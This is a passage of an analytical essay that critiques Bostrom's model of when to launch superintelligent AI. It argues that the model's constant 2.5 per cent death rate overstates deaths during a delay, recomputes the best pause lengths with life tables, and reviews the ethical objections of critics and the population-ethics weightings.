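(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 per cent.

The threshold is so high because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 more years is worth 42 years on average, which is more than the 40 years people would have without AI. The threshold is much lower if AI achieves less. If success raises remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching is worthwhile only when the risk is below 33.3 per cent, or below 66.7 per cent if life also becomes twice as good.

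This comparison depends only on the average number of years people have left, so using a life table changes it very little. With an average of 44.8 years instead of 40, the threshold is 96.8 per cent. For a gain of 20 years, it is 31 per cent.

Access to the treatments matters more. A commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why everyone should be expected to live longer, when rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If one person in ten lived 1,400 years and the rest had ordinary lifespans, the average would be 180 years and the threshold 75 per cent. If only one in a hundred benefited, the threshold would be 23 per cent.

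### Choosing a launch date

People could also launch the AI later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's timing model compares that reduction in risk with the deaths that happen during the delay.

Before launch, everyone has the same annual death rate, m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction of itself each year, at a continuous rate r. (A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to r = 0.105.) If the launch comes after t years, each person can expect to live

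E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

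If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8 months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent and 13.8 years when it starts at 80 per cent. Faster research shortens the two longer delays. If the risk halves every year, the best delays are 2.6, 3.9 and 4.6 years respectively. An early launch can also be best when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the model even when the risk is 50 per cent.

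Bostrom then gives later years less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the delay rises from zero to 29 years.

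If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the 2.6-year delay falls to zero. But most people would refuse a coin flip that could either double their remaining life or end it, which suggests that they value each additional year less than the one before. When Bostrom also accounts for this, using estimates from health economics, the delay rises to 1.1 years.

### Pausing once the AI is ready

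Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Researchers must work on weaker systems until developers have built a dangerous one. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study that system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He then expects progress to slow as they run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the AI is ready now. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half, for example from 20 to 10.5 per cent. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent. If it starts at 80 per cent, the best pause lasts 6.3 years, until the rate at which the risk falls drops to 2 per cent a year.

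If people can also speed up the AI's development, doing so is often best in Bostrom's model. He sums up the strategy of building AI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AI would normally take ten years to build, during which the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years early.

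If developers can test how dangerous the system is, they do better to let the results determine when they launch than to fix the length of the pause in advance. Bostrom models a developer who begins with no idea which of seven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, is the true risk. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, so the developer launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. When the AI is ready now and later research is slow, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. When research is faster, testing shortens the wait by about two years.

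Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military projects, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He considers a pause by the leading developer alone relatively safe, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

### The death rate is too high

All these delays depend on how many people die while waiting. At a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, 22 per cent of people alive today die within ten years and 53 per cent within 30. On the survivor curve, the figures are 8 and 30 per cent. The two calculations do not agree until about 70 years from now, when both give a total of about 83 per cent.

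The paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is inconsistent with its model. It amounts to 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At the model's rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about 570,000 people would die every day.

The error comes from turning an average of 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. Real death rates start low and rise with age, so people can have 44.8 years left on average while fewer than 1 per cent of them die each year. Using this better average would not fix the problem, because a constant rate based on 44.8 years would still mean that 20 per cent of people die in the first ten years.

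Most criticism of the paper has been about its ethics. One commenter reran the timing formula and found a misprint in Bostrom's results, where a delay of 31.4 years is given as 14.3, but kept the constant death rate. Another complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. This complaint is roughly right about the death rate. The model applies a rate of 2.5 per cent a year to everyone, including children, and in the world life table that rate is typical of people aged about 70.

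### The delays with real death rates

For example, if the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of itself each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. This gains people 2 per cent of 1,400 years, or 28 years each on average. At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each loses an 80 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. The average loss across everyone is also 28 years, so waiting achieves almost nothing. At the real death rate of about 0.73 per cent, the average loss is only 8 years, and waiting is clearly better.

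The condition derived for Habryka's rule covers other levels of risk, P. Another year's wait is worthwhile while

0.1 × P/(1 − P) > the annual death rate.

At a 20 per cent risk, the left-hand side is 0.025, which equals the death rate in Bostrom's model. On the survivor curve, waiting remains worthwhile for about eight years, until the risk has fallen to 8.6 per cent. The left-hand side is then 0.0094, and the death rate of the ageing group has risen to the same level.

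This rule leaves out the ordinary years that people live before the launch. To include them, we can replace the constant death rate in Bostrom's formula with the rate from the survivor curve, h(t). Waiting then pays while

rP + m₁ > h(t) × (1 − P).

With this correction, the best delay is about nine years instead of eight months. An immediate launch gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting nine years raises this to about 1,206 on the survivor curve but lowers it to 1,039 in Bostrom's model. The next table applies the same correction to other cases, without discounting.

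| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk | Best delay at a constant 2.5% death rate | Best delay on the survivor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | none | 9 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14 years | 28 years |
| 10% | 5% | none | none |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 5% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
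| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 50% | 80% | 4.6 years | 6.1 years |

In Bostrom's model, if research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately is best whenever that risk is below about 19 per cent. With real death rates, the limit is about 6 per cent.

These results depend little on the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom says he chose somewhat arbitrarily. If success let people live a million years, the nine-year delay would shrink only to a little over eight. Discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the delay from nine years to about 11, compared with 2.6 in Bostrom's model. Discounting also makes the life table matter for the choice between launching now and never. The threshold is about 31 per cent with the life table, instead of 44 with a constant death rate, which overstates how many people die early, when years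 count most.

Using real death rates changes the result most when the risk is very high and research does nothing to reduce it. In Bostrom's model, launching at once is best at a risk of 95 per cent, because a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years, and people otherwise have only 40 left. With real death rates, people can live many more ordinary years first and still have a good chance of being alive at the launch. The best delay is therefore about 22 years, even though the launch is no safer by then.

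With a constant death rate, launching now is better than never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 97 per cent, and the same threshold applies when the alternative is waiting a year for no safety benefit. With real death rates, launching now is better than never launching up to a risk of 96.8 per cent, but better than waiting the year only up to about 90 per cent.

The argument for a short pause once the AI is ready holds up better. In the scenario where AI is ready now and the risk is 20 per cent, the best pause is still 1.3 years. At 50 per cent, it rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. The case for speeding up the AI's development is weaker. If it would normally take ten years to build, rushing is still the best plan at a starting risk of 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, the best launch date is about 11 years from now, which people could reach by building the AI at the normal pace and then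 pausing for 1.3 years. (These results leave out discounting and Bostrom's other adjustments, which do not change his answers in these cases.)

Bostrom's own tests show that the best length of pause depends on the death rate. If AI is ready now and the risk is 50 per cent, he calculates that a medical breakthrough cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The actual death rate is already less than a third of the one his model assumes without such a breakthrough, though he treats a low rate as something a future discovery might bring.

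### Accepting a high risk of killing everyone

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter objected that a 97 per cent chance of everyone dying would then be no worse than certain death for 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The commenter expected almost everyone to find the second option horrible. The first is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because it probably leaves nobody to have children.

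Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent threshold shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what this one leaves out. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting technology progress. And the second deal would leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

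The commenter answered that the later models also favour taking high risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's timing formula favours launching after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. With real death rates, it favours launching after about 19 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. The correction weakens this objection but does not remove it, because any method that adds up expected life-years will favour taking some chance of killing everyone in exchange for enough extra life.

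Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. For example, a few people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero, so including outcomes worse than death would lower every threshold and lengthen many of the delays.

### The young and the old

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people are more likely to die during a wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people should. He also argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would bring the launch forward.

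With the world life table and a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 30-year-old who cared only about their own lifespan would do best to wait about 18 years, a 60-year-old about five, and someone over about 71 not at all. The nine-year delay for the whole population is a compromise between these ages, and Bostrom's 8-month delay is close to what a 70-year-old would choose.

People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom notes that they might want an earlier one for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

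If people recalculated the best delay every year for everyone then alive, they would wait longer, because newborns keep the world's death rate near 0.77 per cent, while the rate among today's people rises as they age. In the example, the delay would increase from nine years to about 11. The wait would not go on forever, as one commenter worried, because the risk falls each year and eventually becomes too low to justify more deaths.

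Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay for a different reason. The people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, because by the time they grow old, others may have replaced them.

### Counting only people alive today

Several critics objected to the paper's moral basis. Jan Kulveit argued that it reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Habryka, whose own argument about delay also considered only the living, called the approach "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He added that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

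Bostrom answered that he sees this viewpoint as only one part of a more complete ethical view, and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. Several of his earlier papers considered all possible future people instead. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever live.

Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer delay. One commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, and people still expect to live another 1,008 years. On the survivor curve, the same sacrifice allows a wait of about 24 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 1.6 per cent.

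In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for faster AI while leaving himself able to deny it by saying, if critics call the conclusion reckless, that he was only exploring one moral viewpoint. Bostrom postponed the analysis that includes future generations, and Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He fears that politicians and AI executives will treat the results as a guide to policy.

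Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, but he also gives practical advice to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down near the end. Häggström's worry is therefore reasonable, particularly because the advice to move quickly depends partly on the inflated death rate. Häggström is also troubled that the model can favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. That result occurs when research makes no progress. With real death rates, the model favours waiting 22 years in the same case.

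Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He expects most people to refuse a serious risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he regards overriding them for their own good as unacceptable paternalism. Bostrom had answered a similar point from Kulveit by separating the question of who should decide from the analysis of the risks. A patient makes the final decision about surgery, but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks.

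In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends focusing on people alive today. He expects AI to bring billions of people better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He observes that when people discuss anything other than AI, they rarely demand a justification in terms of the next billion years.

That defends Barnett's choice of whom to count, but how fast to go still depends on the size of the risk. Another supporter of acceleration conceded in the comments on Bostrom's paper that the case for it depends largely on the risk being low. According to the survivor curve, if safety research can reduce the risk by 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch is best for people alive today only if the risk is below about 6 per cent. If delay would reduce the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the limit rises to 38 per cent.

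### Other routes to a longer life

How much people lose from delay also depends on whether they must wait for superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom's main results assume that other medical progress will not extend lives. A commenter complained that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely other medical progress is to extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years.

Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Most people alive today could then expect to survive the wait.

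Even if death rates were only cut to half their present level for the whole wait, the nine-year delay in the example would lengthen to about 14 years. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, an essay on brain preservation, takes its title from a statement by Amodei in August 2026. He thinks cures for most diseases will be possible within about five to ten years. If AI short of superintelligence can provide these cures, people will have less reason to hurry towards more dangerous systems.

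People could also fund research on slowing ageing directly, as a participant in Habryka's exchange proposed. Kuruc and Manley argue that this work is neglected and would have enormous social benefits, although nobody knows how long it would take. Other commenters suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, people who die and are preserved during a delay could still benefit from safe AI.

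Bostrom agreed that progress in either preserving people or treating ageing would make a longer delay better for people alive today. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods already work well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. He added that research on ageing has been slow and that a new treatment might be too expensive for most of the world. He hoped that AI could speed up this research before it became superintelligent, and saw that as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

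## The same delay under other ways of counting

Postponing a catastrophe from today to ten years from now gains people alive today about 80 billion life-years, or 21 per cent of what prevention would gain them. That total depends on several disputable choices. It leaves out everyone born later, and it gives equal weight to healthy and unhealthy years, near and distant years, and the years of the young and the old.

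### People born during the delay

At INED's rate of 16.0 births per 1,000 people, about 1.33 billion children would be born during the ten-year delay. They would live an average of just under five years before the catastrophe, or about 6.4 billion life-years in total. Including these years raises the gain from 80 billion to 86 billion life-years.

The catastrophe would then kill about 1.28 billion of these children, who would otherwise have lived another 92 billion years in total. The delay raises the number of people killed from 8.30 to 8.90 billion, and the life-years lost from 372 to 384 billion. Postponement is slightly worse by these measures, which count only the eventual loss and leave out the decade that everyone has lived in the meantime.

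Participants in the 2025 exchange with Habryka disagreed about whether such children count as future people. One had assumed that a person who cares only about "the 8 billion" would also care about anyone born in the next 20 years, but decided that this already amounts to caring about future people in general. Another thought that preventing a birth is different from waiting for a child to be born and then killing it. This participant wrote that if someone sets off events today that end humanity in 2035, the victims could be the people alive both today and in 2035, everyone alive in 2035, or everyone alive in 2035 plus the descendants they would have had. The participant guessed that the first answer would be the least common.

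The next table applies the three answers to the ten-year delay, in billions of life-years.

| Who counts | Ten-year delay | Prevention | Delay as share of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 80 | 372 | 21% |
| Also everyone born during the ten years | 86 | 470 | 18% |
| Everyone, for years lived up to 2100 | 86 | about 720 | 12% |

Generations that would be born after the postponed date of the catastrophe add to the gain from prevention but not to the gain from delay, because none of their years fall within the delay. If ten billion people were alive at any given time over the next million years, as in the biosecurity calculation that Thorstad criticises, the delay would gain less than 0.001 per cent as many years of life as prevention.

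For a more distant catastrophe, the choice of whom to count also changes the value of the delay. If the catastrophe is due in 30 years, a ten-year delay gains people alive today 53 billion life-years, but it gains everyone alive at the time about 100 billion, because the UN expects a population of around ten billion. If everyone alive at the time is counted, the gain from delay no longer falls as the default date moves later.

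That larger figure depends on future births. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a projection by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick in which the world's population peaks at 9 billion in 2056. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. On the lower projection, the delay 30 years from now would gain about 90 billion life-years. Even a fifth fewer births would lower the gain from the immediate delay by only 1.3 billion life-years.

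In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis notes that counting only people who already exist implies a short time horizon. A project to reduce the risk would be worth less in ten years, because some of today's people will have died and the people born since hardly count. Lewis contrasts this with counting everyone who will exist whatever we do. On that view, planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still harms the people it kills, but the loss of the descendants they would have had does not count.

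Who will exist "whatever we do" depends on which options we compare. A child born in 2031 exists if the catastrophe is delayed or prevented, but not if it happens today. So the child doesn't count when we compare the delay with a catastrophe today, and the delay gains 80 billion life-years. The child does count when we compare prevention with the delay, and prevention gains another 384 billion. The two steps add up to 464 billion life-years, but going directly from a catastrophe today to prevention gains only 372 billion.

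The mismatch comes from treating the creation of a happy person as neither good nor bad. If never being born is exactly as good as living for either 5 years or 75, then living for 5 years must be as good as living for 75. People who hold the neutral view can reply that the ranking of two outcomes depends on which other outcomes are available, but then they must give up adding successive gains together.

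A further difficulty, raised by a commenter on Lewis's essay, is that almost anything we do changes which children are later conceived, so a view of this kind has to consider the number of people rather than particular individuals. Another commenter observed that most defenders of such views count future bad lives but not future good ones. For those defenders, births during a delay could only lower the delay's value.

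### Healthy years

Global Issues reports that WHO estimates worldwide life expectancy in 2023 at 73.3 years and healthy life expectancy at 62.8. Healthy life expectancy reduces each year according to the severity of a person's illnesses and disabilities, so a year with a condition rated at 0.2 counts as 0.8 of a healthy year. On average, a year of life counts as 0.86 of a healthy year.

If every life-year were multiplied by 0.86, the delay would still gain 21 per cent as much as prevention. But health declines with age. According to *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 359 diseases and injuries*, women aged 65 in 2017 could expect another 18.7 years, equivalent to 13.7 healthy ones, and men another 15.9, equivalent to 12.0. A year after 65 therefore counts as about 0.74 of a healthy year. To match WHO's average for a whole life, a year before 65 must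 count as about 0.88.

About 13 per cent of the years that people alive today will live in the next decade come at age 65 or over, compared with about a third of all their remaining years. Adjusting for health lowers the gain from an immediate ten-year delay from 80 to 69 billion years and the gain from prevention from 372 to 312 billion, so the delay's share of the gain from prevention rises to 22 per cent. If the catastrophe is due in 50 years, about 60 per cent of the years that a ten-year delay adds come after age 65, and adjusting for health lowers the gain from 30 to about 24 billion.

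Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, measure the world's health in a similar way. For each age group, mostly spanning five years, they subtract the average disability from 1 and multiply the result by the number of people. Using only two groups, as here, slightly understates the difference between near and distant years. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, found that ill health accumulates throughout adult life, not just in the last years.

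Hay and colleagues also found that people worldwide lost the equivalent of 10.7 years of life to poor health in 2023, up from 8.8 in 1990, because survival improved faster than health. Falling death rates would add about 25 billion life-years to the gain from prevention, nearly all of them at older ages. If each counts as 0.74 of a healthy year, they add about 19 billion healthy years. The 10.7-year estimate is uncertain, with a range of 8.2 to 13.7, but an error in it would affect the gains from delay and prevention in much the same way.

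Lewis expected a health adjustment to make only a modest difference. It would halve the total only if everyone lived with a disability about as severe as major depression or blindness. The adjustment here lowers the gain from prevention by 16 per cent.

Even that may be too much, judging by what old people prefer. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They therefore valued a year in their current health at at least 0.92 of a year in excellent health. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

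All these figures are based on the assumption that an extra year is good for the person who lives it. One of Lewis's commenters doubted that this is true of the average human life. Lewis replied that in the 2014 wave of the World Values Survey, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of people called themselves happy, though data were missing for many poorer countries. The commenter answered that evolution may have led people to overrate their own lives.

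### Discounting later years

At the 3 per cent discount rate in Bostrom's timing model, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and a year of life 50 years from now counts less than a quarter as much. Bostrom treats discounting as pure time preference, or caring less about something only because it happens later. The survivor curve already includes the chance of dying before a given year, so raising the discount rate to allow for it would count it twice.

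We discount future life-years at 3 per cent a year by multiplying each point on the survivor curve by e^(−0.03t) before measuring the area. This halves the gain from prevention, from 372 to 185 billion life-years. The gain from an immediate ten-year delay falls less, from 80 to 69 billion, so it is now 37 per cent of the gain from prevention instead of 21 per cent.

| Default date | Ten-year delay, undiscounted | Ten-year delay, discounted | Prevention, discounted | Delay's share, undiscounted | Delay's share, discounted |
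|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 69 | 185 | 21% | 37% |
| In 10 years | 72 | 46 | 116 | 25% | 40% |
| In 30 years | 53 | 19 | 40 | 34% | 47% |
| In 50 years | 30 | 6 | 10 | 48% | 58% |

Discounting increases the value of an immediate ten-year delay from less than three times to almost 12 times that of one that starts in 50 years. It also makes a delay more valuable relative to reducing the risk. If a catastrophe would otherwise be certain today, the immediate ten-year delay is worth as much as lowering its probability by 37 percentage points with discounting, up from 21 without it.

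The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1.5 per cent, which Bostrom uses as a low rate, the delay gains 74 billion life-years, or 29 per cent of the 253 billion that prevention gains.

The case against discounting is that a 60th birthday will mean as much to someone who is ten today as it does to someone who turns 60 this year. Discounting also makes the value of a delay change as its start date approaches. A ten-year delay that starts in 30 years is worth 19 billion discounted life-years today, but the same calculation made in 2056 would give 46 billion.

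Discounting also limits how much future generations can add. If the world's population stayed near ten billion for ever, all future life-years would total only about 315 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. The ten-year delay would gain about 74 billion of these, or nearly a quarter, including the life-years of children born during it. Without discounting, the delay's share of an endless future would be practically zero.

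### Priority for the old or the young

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. To apply it to years of life, we have to decide whether old or young people are worse off. Bostrom considers four possible answers.

If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old should get more weight. When the catastrophe is certain, this makes a delay that starts soon more valuable, because people now 65 and over receive about 9 per cent of the life-years from an immediate ten-year delay, compared with 3 per cent of those from prevention and almost none of those from a delay that starts in 50 years. In Bostrom's model, extra weight for the old instead favours an earlier launch.

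If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young should get more weight, which favours prevention and distant delays. Bostrom rejects this view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and there is one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just because he has lived for less time.

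Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare **total lifespans**, which would give those two patients equal claims. It is unclear whether this favours near or distant delays for the world as a whole. At today's death rates, a newborn can expect to live to 73.8 and an 80-year-old to 88.5, so the young would get more weight, which favours distant delays. But a 30-year-old can expect to live to about 67 in Nigeria and 86 in Japan. Giving Nigerians more weight favours near delays, since fewer of them will be alive to benefit from distant ones. Bostrom also expects medical progress to give today's young people in rich countries longer lives than most of their elders, which would reduce the weight of the young there.

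The fourth answer, the **full cup**, is that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. If years after 70 count for nothing, an immediate delay loses much less of its value than prevention or a distant delay does.

The table illustrates three of the answers with simple weights, in billions of life-years. The choice of double weight is arbitrary.

| Weighting | Ten-year delay from now | Ten-year delay from 50 years away | Prevention today | Immediate delay as share of prevention |
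|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 80 | 30 | 372 | 21% |
| Double weight for people now 65 and over | 87 | 30 | 383 | 23% |
| Double weight for people now under 20 | 106 | 51 | 549 | 19% |
| Only years before age 70 | 73 | 17 | 281 | 26% |

Bostrom argues against the full-cup view. He thinks people see little value in life after 70 mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of abilities. Better medicine could change that. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that eliminating ageing-related diseases would add 17.4 years to life expectancy and 20.4 to healthy life expectancy, so people would spend fewer years in poor health.

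Medical ethics has a related idea called the "fair innings", a cricketing metaphor for a reasonable length of life. The economist Alan Williams, quoted in *One and done?*, wrote that dying is always a misfortune for someone who wants to live, but "it is not a tragedy to die in old age". He proposed giving more value to years gained by people who would otherwise miss a fair innings, as *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* explains. The philosopher John Harris set the threshold at 70 and gave everyone below it equal priority, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*.

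Bostrom distinguishes this from the full-cup view because a fair innings depends on how long people normally live. If most people lived to 500, dying at 70 would be unfair, even for someone whose cup was already full.

If what matters is how many people reach 70, delaying an imminent catastrophe looks much less valuable. A ten-year delay would let roughly 600 million people reach that age, mostly those already in their sixties, which is about a tenth of the 5.9 billion who would reach it if the catastrophe were prevented. If the catastrophe is due in 50 years, a ten-year delay would let about 970 million more people reach 70, half as many as prevention would. The later delay helps more people because about twice as many people today are aged 10 to 19 as are in their sixties.

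Another rule, proportional shortfall, compares the share of remaining healthy life that each person loses. A catastrophe today would take all of it from everyone, so the rule would give nobody priority. An immediate ten-year delay would give the average 80-year-old about 80 per cent of their remaining years, but a 10-year-old only 15 per cent. With that delay, the rule would then give priority to the young, who would still lose a larger share. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that in surveys, people's preferences fitted the fair innings best and proportional shortfall next.

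Hospitals faced similar choices during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Systemising triage*, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society advised giving priority to younger patients when medical needs were similar. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the fair-innings approach, which the ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity. Treating one patient can leave another without a bed, but delaying a catastrophe gives time to people of every age at once, so age weights matter only when people compare the delay with another policy.

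Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that fairness cannot justify giving all old people low priority, because their lives have differed so much, partly through injustices of gender, race, class and disability. He accepts a limited priority for infants and children, since people who die in childhood are always among the worst off. A catastrophe today would kill about 2.4 billion people under 18. After a ten-year delay, about 1 billion of the people alive today would still be under 18. Including children born during the delay brings the number to about 2.3 billion, almost the same as today.
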